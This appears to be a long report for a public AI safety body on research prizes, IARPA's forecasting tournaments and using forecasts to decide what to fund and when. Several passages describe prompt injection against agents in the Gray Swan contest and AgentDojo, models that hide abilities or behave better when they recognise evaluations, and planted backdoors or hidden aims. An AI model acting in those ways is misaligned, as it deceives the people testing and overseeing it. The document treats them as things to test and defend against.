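The organisers had offered up to $250,000, including a top prize of $100,000, but gave only eleven third prizes of $5,000, or $55,000 in total. In one winning task, models had to end a famous saying with a different word, and the larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending. However, researchers at Google soon tried the eleven tasks on a larger model and found that performance kept getting worse on only four. A public body could have used the tasks as tests, but would have been wrong to assume that the trends would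 continue.

The prize for "eliciting latent knowledge" had a more ambitious aim, which was to find a way to train an AI system to report what it knows. Suppose a system guards a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief swaps the diamond for a picture of one. The system may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but if people trained it by rewarding answers that looked right to them, it may have learned to say what a person watching the screen would believe.

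In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, offered prizes of up to $50,000 for ideas. Its researchers judged each proposal by trying to think of a case in which it would fail. They received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, with no single prize above $20,000. Nobody solved the problem. The contest brought new people into the field and produced a useful collection of ideas with the reasons they fail, but it produced nothing that an official could use to approve or reject a model.

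In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a public red-teaming contest with backing from UK AISI and several AI companies. Entrants tried to make AI agents break their rules, for example by hiding instructions in material the agents would read. They made more than a million attempts and succeeded against every model tested. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, and the organisers turned the strongest attacks into a test for later models.

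That result showed ministers and companies that, if they gave any of those agents access to sensitive systems, they shouldn't rely on its own safeguards to keep it safe. The prizes cost less than $200,000, under half the price of UK AISI's contract with Pattern Labs, and drew a much wider range of attackers than one firm could employ.

A contest like this is a good way to prove that a safeguard fails but a poor way to show that one works, because if nobody breaks a model, the entrants may have gone after easier targets. It is much better evidence of safety when a contractor fails to break the model after showing the body that it can find planted weaknesses. Some subjects don't belong in a public contest. A prize for getting a model to help with a biological weapon, for example, would encourage strangers to collect dangerous information.

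### When nobody agrees what success looks like

Suppose a body offered £10 million for a way to make AI systems reliably honest. It would need a test to decide who had won, and no existing test could tell an honest system from one that had learned to behave honestly under testing. (Forecasting contests avoid this difficulty, because events settle who was right.)

A large prize makes a weak test more dangerous. Say each team has a 2% chance of finding a real solution and a 10% chance of finding something that passes the test without solving the problem. With ten teams, the chance that somebody passes is:

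1 − 0.88^10 ≈ 0.72

But only one in six passing entries would actually work. With a hundred teams, the body would almost certainly have to pay someone, and the winning entry would be no more likely to work. A grant holder who notices that a method only appears to work can say so in a paper, but someone about to win £10 million has a strong reason to keep quiet. An AI company could then cite the prize as evidence that its model was safe.

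The best argument for small prizes is that they can pay for better tests. The Inverse Scaling Prize and the red-teaming contest both did so to some extent. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, later offered $250,000 for new safety tests. One winner was AgentDojo, which checks whether hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent. The US centre had already used AgentDojo before the judges announced the winners, so the prize rewarded a good test but probably didn't prompt its creation.

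Someone still has to judge whether a new test is any good. This is much easier if the body pays people to break tests, because each successful attempt gives staff an example they can run. For instance, UK AISI could publish a draft test for models that hide their abilities and offer £10,000 for each model that passes while hiding an ability. The entrant would hand over the model and the trick that reveals the ability, and staff could check both in an afternoon. If twenty people won in the first month, UK AISI would know not to use the test, having spent £200,000 on prizes.

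## What did the IARPA forecasting tournaments show?

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, used a forecasting tournament to run an unusually clean research contest. Its Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme (ACE) ran from 2011 to 2015 and showed that training, teamwork and simple arithmetic make forecasts of world events considerably more accurate. The famous claim that its best amateurs beat intelligence analysts who could read secret reports is weaker than it sounds.

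### Five teams and one score

IARPA published its call for proposals, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), on 30 June and gave applicants seven weeks to respond. It wanted ways to combine many people's judgments into one probability. Winners would get a one-year contract that IARPA could renew up to three times. Five research groups, most of them at universities, took part.

Each team recruited its own forecasters and decided how to train them, question them and combine their answers. IARPA chose the questions and did the scoring. Every team got the same questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012, and had to keep its probability for each one up to date. IARPA averaged a team's accuracy over the whole time a question was open, so teams scored better if they were right early.

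The plan also included a control group of forecasters, recruited by a separate team of government testers, who would take the plain average of their answers. The research teams' error had to be 20% lower than the error of that average in the first year, 35% lower in the second and 50% lower in the third. Measuring teams against a control group kept them from looking good just because the year's questions were easy.

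IARPA warned that it would not renew teams that offered only minor improvements on existing methods. Five teams competed for two seasons, until the spring of 2013. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, then continued for two more seasons. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led it at the University of Pennsylvania.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that 482 questions reached an outcome over the four seasons (85, 114, 147 and 136 respectively). Half of them stayed open for less than 82 days. The Good Judgment Project alone started its first season with 2,246 forecasters and its second with 1,648. Participants needed a university degree. Most were American men, and their average age was 36. They were paid a few hundred dollars at most for taking part, and IARPA banned cash rewards for accuracy.

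### The Brier score

The teams were competing for the lowest Brier score. For a question with two possible outcomes, this is the squared error on "yes" plus the squared error on "no". A forecaster who says 80% for an event that then happens scores:

(1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08

A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.50 whatever happens. If the event does not happen, the forecaster who said 80% scores 1.28. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 2. (Many people count only the "yes" half, which gives half these numbers, so it is worth checking before comparing scores from different places.)

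The squares matter because they give forecasters the best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe. The table shows the expected score for three answers from a forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
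| 100% | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 |

She does worse by exaggerating and worse by hedging. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

### What made people more accurate

The Good Judgment Project won easily. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best method beat the simple average of forecasts from untrained people working alone by 60%, and the other teams by 40%. The winners wrote this account, but IARPA set the questions and scored the forecasts.

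A tournament can show which team forecasts best but not why, so the Good Judgment Project ran experiments within its own entry. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project randomly assigned people to get training or not, and to work alone or in a team. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates, and watch for habits such as overconfidence. Team members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning on a website, but each made their own forecast.

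At the end of the first season, the project took the 60 best performers, about the top 2%, called them "superforecasters" and put them in five teams of 12. These are the average individual scores from the second season, for questions open at least a month:

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
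| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week, untrained people working alone did only slightly better than if they had answered 50% to every question. In the middle weeks, training cut their error by 8%, teamwork cut it by 18%, and the two together cut it by 28%. That is a large improvement for a 45-minute course and a website, although the training made no visible difference to teams in the first or last week.

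The superforecasters' lead is larger but harder to interpret, because the project didn't assign them at random. They had already done well, they had a flattering title and good teammates, and they worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. To separate these causes, the project would have had to leave some of its top 2% in ordinary teams without telling them how well they had done. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how the superforecasters would have performed without the label.

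The superforecasters clearly weren't just lucky. If they had been, their results should have fallen back towards the average the next year, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that this didn't happen, two years in a row. Among ordinary forecasters, skill was real but less stable. Atanasov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 between forecasters' ranks in one season and the next, where 1 would mean the same order every year and 0 would mean pure chance. So a sponsor needs many questions to find its best forecasters.

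Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people to see who did well. The better forecasters scored higher on tests of reasoning, political knowledge and open-mindedness. They also spent longer on each question and changed their forecasts more often.

Even good methods can fail badly on a single question. In September 2011, IARPA asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill someone in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the historical rate, and lowered their estimates over the following weeks. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death. The trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. A sponsor who had judged the teams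 on only five questions could easily have picked the wrong one.

### Turning a crowd into one number

IARPA scored each team on a single combined probability, so the teams also had to decide how to pool their forecasters' answers. A plain average works surprisingly well, because people's errors partly cancel out. The Good Judgment Project improved on it by dropping old forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records, and then moving the result away from 50%.

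The last step looks like cheating, but there is a good reason for it. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each then finds a different piece of evidence that moves them to 70%. Their average is 70%. But someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would be more confident than either of them. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7 to 3, so together they give odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%. For any average *p*, the same reasoning gives:

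*p*² ÷ (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 0.84

If the two people had read the same newspaper article, 70% would be the right answer. People in real crowds share some but not all of their information, so the project replaced the 2 in the formula with a number it fitted to earlier seasons. By the fourth season this was 1.5 for ordinary teams, which turns 70% into 78%, and 1.32 for superforecasters, which turns it into 75%. The superforecasters may have needed a smaller adjustment because they had already shared more of what they knew.

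Pushing forecasts too far makes their scores worse. A forecast of 84% scores 0.05 if the event happens and 1.43 if it doesn't, while 70% scores 0.18 and 0.98, where lower is better. Changing 70% to 84% therefore improves the average score only if events that the crowd puts at 70% happen more than 77% of the time. A body that copied the formula without checking its own crowd's record could make its forecasts worse.

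Estimates of how much this arithmetic helps vary widely. Tetlock and colleagues credit it with a 35% improvement over plain averaging, compared with roughly 10% each for training and teamwork. In the fourth season, though, the full method improved on the plain average by only 11% for ordinary teams (0.228 to 0.203) and 6% for superforecasters (0.166 to 0.156). The most likely explanation is that the arithmetic helps most when people work separately, since teams already do some of the pooling when they talk.

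By then, who was in the crowd mattered more than how their forecasts were combined. A plain average of forecasts from 139 superforecasters beat the most sophisticated pooling of forecasts from 430 ordinary forecasters. Even two superforecaster teams, with 24 to 28 people between them, beat the whole ordinary crowd.

### Opinion pools and prediction markets

The main alternative to pooling people's stated probabilities is a prediction market. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $100 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of $30 implies about a 30% chance that the event will happen. The Good Judgment Project's markets used play money.

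The project randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to one of the two approaches and had them forecast 261 events over two seasons. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that market prices were more accurate than a plain average of people's forecasts. But team opinion pools beat the market once the researchers applied their weighting and other adjustments. Their lead was biggest early in long-running questions, when traders have to wait months to find out whether a bet has paid off.

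That result turned out to depend on the kind of market. In the first experiments, traders could trade only with each other, and on an unpopular question there might be nobody to trade with. Atanasov and colleagues compared this with a market in which software always offers a price. The software cut the error by 14%, from 0.245 to 0.211. In the fourth season they compared the better market with team opinion pools:

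| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Opinion pool | 0.203 | 0.156 |

The pools did slightly better in both columns, but that difference could be due to chance. The difference between the two columns is about 21%, which is almost certainly too large to be chance. A manager would therefore probably gain more by working on what separates the columns than by spending months choosing between a market and a pool.

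A sponsor can also use markets and polls together. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) found that combining market prices with the traders' own stated probabilities was more accurate than using prices alone. The stated probabilities added information that the trades hadn't fully revealed.

### Did the amateurs beat the spies?

On 1 November 2013, David Ignatius, a Washington Post columnist, wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst, even though the analysts could see intercepted messages and other classified material. His source was an unnamed participant in the project. The claim spread widely, and Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* repeated it as a fact about superforecasters.

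The best data behind it come from a comparison by Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA. The US intelligence agencies had their own prediction market, where analysts with security clearances traded on some of the questions the ACE teams were forecasting. On 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014, the Good Judgment Project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than that market. Ignatius's figure can't have come entirely from this comparison, because fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when his column appeared.

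That detail comes from Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. They published a correction after critics challenged the claim, and admitted that imprecise wording on the company's website had added to the confusion. The 34.7% result was for a pool of ordinary forecasters and superforecasters. Nobody compared superforecasters alone with the analysts' market, and there are no data on whether any individual superforecaster was better than any individual analyst.

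The critics' main objection is that the comparison mixes up people with methods, because the outsiders' forecasts went through the project's best pooling formula while the analysts' forecasts were plain market prices. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) reports that the project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and that the plain average of its forecasters did notably worse. This suggests that the formula produced much of the lead. The researchers also picked the formula afterwards from about twenty, though several others came within 2% of it.

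The agencies could have used some of the same arithmetic. When Atanasov and colleagues pushed the superforecasters' market prices away from 50%, the error fell about 7%, from 0.173 to 0.161. If the analysts' market had improved as much, that would have closed some, but not most, of the gap.

It is also unclear whether the traders in the analysts' market were typical of intelligence analysts. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, points out that they were a small, self-selected group and may have been better forecasters than their colleagues. If so, the outsiders' result is more impressive. But the traders may also have been making quick guesses on subjects outside their expertise, which would make it less impressive.

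The market also doesn't represent ordinary intelligence work, which consists mostly of written reports. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, tried to compare the two using 41 reports. Reports rarely give numerical probabilities, so readers had to estimate them from the wording. The reports' average Brier score ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 depending on who read them, a wider gap than the one between superforecasters and untrained forecasters in most weeks of the tournament. This is a good reason to ask analysts to write down numerical probabilities.

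A crowd of outsiders, whose forecasts were combined with a good formula, beat a prediction market of cleared analysts across 139 questions in one year. The result is still striking, and it is a reason to doubt that classified information helps much with questions about elections and oil prices. A public AI safety body should be careful about extending it to other kinds of questions, such as what an unreleased model can do, because a crowd reading the news doesn't know what the model's testers know.

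### Adding machines

Goldstein ran IARPA's next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which paired people with machines. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA launches Hybrid Forecasting Competition* lists the competition's subjects as foreign elections, conflicts between states, disease outbreaks and economic indicators.

Statistical models are good at projecting a long series of past figures, such as monthly inflation, but people are better at noticing recent events, such as a finance minister's resignation. IARPA's *HFC Proposers Day* shows that the programme also aimed to find out where human attention was worthwhile. If a model handles the routine questions well, forecasters can concentrate on the others.

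The results favoured combining human and machine forecasts. One competing system, SAGE, showed people the machine's forecasts and then pooled their forecasts with the machine's. It was more accurate than a comparison group of people working without machines. Beating that group is easier than beating the best methods from ACE, so the result doesn't show that machines would add much to a well-run crowd of superforecasters.

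The machines in that competition were mostly conventional statistical models, but machine forecasters now include language models. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested leading models on 464 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The best models had lower (better) Brier scores than the site's general crowd but were well behind a group of expert forecasters. Those models are more than a year old, so the experts' lead may have shrunk or disappeared.

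### What ACE taught about buying research

ACE's design is also relevant to research outside forecasting. In 2010 IARPA didn't know whether markets, training or statistics would work best, but it didn't need to, because it set a numerical target to beat and let five teams choose their own methods. IARPA kept most of the control it would have had under a contract while giving the teams most of the freedom of a grant.

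The arrangement worked because the measure was hard to cheat. Nobody could look up the answers, because they did not exist yet. The teams could suggest questions but not choose them. With around a hundred questions a year, luck mostly evened out.

It also took few resources to run. TrojAI's testers had to build thousands of AI models before they could score any backdoor detector, whereas ACE's testers needed a list of questions, a control group and someone to record what happened.

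The measure did have a loophole. Many questions asked whether something would happen by a certain date, and these closed early if it did. technicalities and colleagues point out that averaging daily scores then rewards people for overstating the chance. Suppose a question runs for ten days, and everyone knows that the event will happen on the first day or not at all. A forecaster believes the chance is 20%. If it happens, the question closes and the first day's forecast is the whole score. If it doesn't, she says 0% for the other nine days, and the first day counts for only a tenth. Her best opening forecast is:

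0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 71%

This is an extreme case, and there is no sign that it decided the contest. But the Brier score is one of the best-understood measures in statistics, and a small change in how IARPA applied it let teams score better on some questions by reporting probabilities they didn't believe. A body that invents a new measure for AI safety should expect worse problems, and should pay someone to look for loopholes before the teams start.

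A single score also misses useful work that doesn't raise it. Tetlock and colleagues warn that the winners of a forecasting tournament may not contribute most to science. One rival group found a way to spot forecasters who were coasting on their teammates' efforts. Another argued for a measure that helps officials weigh false alarms against missed events. Under its rule for renewing contracts, IARPA had little reason to keep such a team if other teams forecast better. A sponsor could reserve a small part of the budget for losing teams with good ideas.

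IARPA also learned more from the winner, the Good Judgment Project, than the contest required. The project had randomly assigned people to receive training or work in teams, so IARPA could tell that each helped, which the rankings alone would not have shown. A public body could require every team, in its contract, to test its main ideas on part of its own entry.

ACE was also slow to produce results. The call came out in June 2010, forecasting began in September 2011, and the first season ended in April 2012. The first full set of results therefore took 22 months, compared with 19 months for a slow grant. Once a crowd is trained, however, it can give a first answer to a new question within days.

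IARPA had planned for that stage too, requiring teams to recruit people who resembled intelligence analysts and to deliver software that the agencies could run themselves. It also set a test in which ordinary users had to interpret the forecasts correctly 85% of the time, and 95% a year later. Even so, the agencies made very little use of the methods.

### Why AI safety rarely has such a measure

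ACE could use the Brier score because its questions had clear answers, usually within three months. Questions in safety research often have no date by which the answer will be known. For example, if a developer's tests suggest that a model is honest, and the model then behaves well for a year, it may be honest or it may not yet have been in a situation where it would lie.

The most serious risks are also meant to be rare. Suppose one expert says that a certain kind of disaster has a 1% chance of happening in each deployment of a model, and another says 0.1%. If the first expert is right, the chance of seeing no disasters in 300 independent deployments is:

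0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

So it would take about 300 deployments without a disaster to fairly reject the higher figure. ACE could settle its teams' disagreements at a rate of a hundred questions a year, but waiting to settle this one would mean risking a disaster.

AI models can also react to the test. A volunteer's forecast of a coup in Zimbabwe doesn't affect whether the coup happens, but a model that recognises an evaluation may behave better during it. The score would then measure how well the model recognises tests, and every team could improve its results without making progress on the real problem.

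Some safety questions can be settled within weeks, such as how a new model will score on an existing test. For questions that won't be settled in time, the body has to build a test whose answer it already knows. For a contest on detecting hidden aims, it could train models with aims it had chosen and keep the list secret, much as TrojAI's testers did with backdoors. This would give the teams a shared score that is fairly hard to game, but a detector that finds every planted aim could still miss one that a model had picked up by accident.

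## Can forecasting tell a safety body what to fund and when to act?

Forecasting can help a safety body decide what to fund, but it is better at showing when to act. AI systems now predict world events about as well as the best human forecasters, and much more cheaply. However, forecasters of every kind have underestimated how fast AI would progress, and governments with access to accurate forecasts have mostly ignored them.

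### What governments did with good forecasts

The US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market for about ten years, and some 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts on it. One official estimated that analysts cited the results in only 10 to 20 finished reports. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, took the market over from IARPA and then handed it back. IARPA's leaders decided that their job was research, not running a finished system, and the funding expired in 2020.

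The UK government launched its own tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies forecast events such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). It had 2,000 forecasters by early 2023, when INFER (2023), a similar American programme, announced that the two would compare answers to identical questions. The latest public record of Cosmic Bazaar seems to be INFER's set of joint questions, some about AI, which closed on 1 January 2024. Public accounts of its forecasts changing a decision are hard to find.

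Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 American national security professionals about why the forecasts went unused. One analyst had assumed the market was for bored colleagues without "an actual job". By the researchers' count, 60% blamed bureaucratic politics, for example because no office was responsible for the forecasts and analysts gained nothing by citing them. Another 56% said decision-makers weren't interested in probabilities, and 48% said people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were (some gave more than one reason).

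These percentages partly reflect the question, because people asked how to turn new forecasting projects into permanent programmes tend to talk about budgets and offices. But only 8% mentioned difficulty of use, so a better website probably wouldn't have saved the market.

One interviewee argued that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. This is the most serious complaint, because it implies that officials were right to ignore the numbers. The complaint is often true when someone picks the forecasting question first and looks for a decision afterwards, but a public AI safety body can start with the decision.

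Many interviewees thought a senior champion would solve the problem, and 60% would require analysts to mention the forecasts and explain any disagreement. Others feared that analysts would treat a requirement as a formality. A body with about a hundred technical staff would find this easier than the whole US intelligence system, since one director can ask for a probability in every funding proposal. How forecasts are presented also matters. The Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, ran a competition in 2026 to turn forecasts about AI into four-page briefs for an official with 15 minutes to read and 48 hours to make a recommendation.

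### How forecasters have done on AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. The organisers wanted to know whether argument would bring opposing views closer, and whether people who forecast the next few years well have distinctive views about the distant future.

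The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to reach an outcome. These are the average probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
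| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups predicted much slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Their errors on the four outcomes are closer to one mistake than four, since all the outcomes depended on how fast language models improved. The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. For example, superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

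Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that continued the current trend, and even the group's median forecast didn't clearly beat it. Trend lines had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities. Still, a body that wants to know next year's test scores should start by extending the current trend, then ask people what might change it.

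In 2025 the institute began a three-year panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared some of its forecasts with events. Todd, a member of the panel, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was a higher forecast than most. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Most panellists expected AI to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July.

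The experts also underestimated the pace of AI progress, though by less than the superforecasters did. Most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now. So a safety body should trust forecasts about what models can do less than forecasts about how quickly the economy will change.

Todd traces his forecasting errors to two habits and says his forecasts improved once he corrected them. He had given too much weight to the chance that progress would return to its slower pre-2024 pace. He had also read small gains on hard tests as small progress, when a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much improvement as one from 10% to 20%. By his count, AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic, so a body that corrects for past errors must be careful not to overcorrect.

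### AI systems as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent news, breaks a question into smaller ones and combines forecasts from several models.

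The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with people's predictions from 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in making this objection, but the institute admits the same weakness and planned to collect new human predictions in autumn 2026.

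*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) identifies another problem, which is that ForecastBench gives entrants the market price for questions taken from prediction markets. By August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters it had tested had done worse than that price, and none had clearly beaten it. An entrant could therefore have matched the superforecasters on these questions largely by copying the price. A safety body's own questions won't usually come with a market price.

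Metaculus, the forecasting website, runs a fairer comparison because its human professionals and AI systems answer new questions in the same season without seeing each other's forecasts. Its head-to-head score for a yes-or-no question is:

100 × ln(AI team's probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability)

In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team averaged −20 against the professionals, which means it typically gave the correct answer about 57% where they gave it 70%. Metaculus reports that the average had risen to −1.25 by spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer, equivalent to 69.8% where the professionals gave 70%, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. A team of the ten best systems did much better than a team of all 274, which scored −12, so a body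 should pool a few good systems rather than all available ones.

De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes AI agents, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that such agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August. These results are good evidence that AI now forecasts ordinary public events about as well as top professionals. This matters to a safety body mainly because AI forecasts are cheaper. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A body could put a hundred questions to an AI system every morning and see which answers had changed.

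However, AI forecasters seem to underestimate AI progress, as human forecasters do. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' seven famous Millennium Prize problems that year. According to Todd, AI seemed to have solved one by September, although fully validating the result could take several years.

### When to start work: a dated warning

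Suppose a body has a cyber test that still distinguishes strong models from weak ones, and a replacement would take five months to build, as UK AISI's Zero Energy range did. Staff could ask:

*Will a model that anyone can pay to use complete this test in at least half of ten or more attempts, in results published by 30 June?*

Say that starting on the replacement now would cost £300,000 in delays to other work, and would avoid a £1 million loss if a model beats the old test by June. (The costs and probabilities in this example and the next two are invented.) The body should start if the probability is above:

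£300,000 ÷ £1 million = 30%

Here a forecast of 40% would lead to a different decision than a forecast of 20%. The director can approve the threshold in advance, so that engineers begin when the forecast crosses it, without waiting for a meeting.

The body should also adjust for forecasters' record on AI. If, judging by past questions, the true odds are about double the stated ones, a forecast of 25% (odds of 1 to 3) becomes 40% (2 to 3), and the engineers should start. The correction will be rough for the first few years, because a single burst of progress can settle a dozen questions at once.

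### What to fund: a conditional forecast

A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens. A body considering a £450,000 study of how well people supervise AI agents could ask two questions:

*If we fund this study, will we change our guidance on human oversight within two years?*

*If we do not fund it, will we change the guidance within two years?*

Suppose good forecasters answer 40% and 14%. If better guidance is worth £4 million, the gap of 26 percentage points seems to make the study worth about £1 million. But a body is more likely to fund the study when ministers already care about oversight, and in that case the guidance would probably change anyway. The forecasters could be working from these figures:

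| | Ministers interested (40% likely) | Ministers not interested (60% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the body funds the study | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that guidance changes with the study | 50% | 15% |
| Chance that guidance changes without it | 40% | 10% |

These figures produce answers of 40% and 14%, so the forecasters have made no mistake. Yet the study itself raises the chance of new guidance by only:

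0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 percentage points

That makes it worth £280,000, which is less than it costs.

One remedy Alexander describes is to add the other causes to the question. Forecasters would give separate answers for interested and uninterested ministers, and for every combination with the other causes. Ten yes-or-no causes make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people, but AI could handle them. This removes only the bias from causes that somebody thought to list. At least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. When the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Its researchers are now using a computer strategy game, which they can replay with a single change, to measure how well AI predicts causes.

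The body could also choose by lottery among proposals that reviewers can't separate, and tell forecasters so beforehand. Forecasters could then infer nothing about ministers from the decision to fund, and the same forecasters would answer 29% and 22%, which differ by the correct amount. This fixes the causal problem completely, but only for proposals the body is willing to leave to chance. The body can also score only one forecast in each pair, because it either funds a study or doesn't.

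### Predicting a result before paying for it

A body can also ask what a study will find. Suppose it is considering a £300,000 experiment on whether human reviewers catch more sabotage in AI-written code when a second AI flags suspicious lines. It would recommend the tool if the catch rate rose by at least 5 percentage points. Before paying, it asks 30 researchers:

*By how many percentage points will the tool raise the catch rate?*

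If their pooled answers imply a 95% chance of at least 5 points, the body would recommend the tool without the experiment. Even a perfect experiment would change that decision only 5% of the time. If a mistaken recommendation costs £2 million, the experiment is worth at most:

0.05 × £2 million = £100,000

The body should save its money or run something smaller. If the researchers were split and the chance was 55%, the experiment would be worth up to £900,000.

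There is some evidence that people can predict research results. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academics to predict how 15 different incentives would affect online workers' effort at a dull typing task. The average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of individual forecasts. Senior and highly cited academics were no more accurate than other academics, and non-experts were about as good as academics at ranking the incentives. A safety body should therefore ask thirty people, including students, rather than one eminent professor.

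Predicting whether a finding is real appears to be harder. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber and colleagues (2015) ran markets on attempts to repeat published psychology studies. The markets correctly predicted the results of 71% of the 41 attempts. About four in ten attempts succeeded, so always betting on failure would have been right roughly 60% of the time.

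Neither study involved AI safety, where researchers have less experience of similar experiments and may all be wrong in the same way. If the true chance is 80% when they say 95%, the sabotage experiment is worth £400,000 and the body should run it. A body could find out how far to trust its forecasters by collecting predictions for every study it funds, which would take each person a few minutes. Until it has done this for a few dozen studies, it should use the forecasts to shrink or reorder its experiments more often than to cancel them.

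### Risks too distant to score

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also forecasts catastrophes. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 10% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, it will cause a disaster by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity. With slow progress, the figure is 2%. Nobody will be able to score these forecasts in time to use them. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, so checking who was right about last year's test scores does little to show a safety body whose long-term forecasts to believe.

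The usual reply is to look for nearer events on which the optimists and pessimists disagree. For example, the median expert expects Americans to report $31 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 in a world of rapid AI progress, and $25 billion in a world of slow progress. The problem is that one such answer moves the long-term estimate very little. Suppose a minister gives equal weight to two camps, one that puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and another that puts it at 1%. The first camp gives a 60% chance to some event next year and the second gives 40%. If the event happens, the first camp deserves 60% of the weight, and the minister's estimate moves from 5.5% to:

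0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1% = 6.4%

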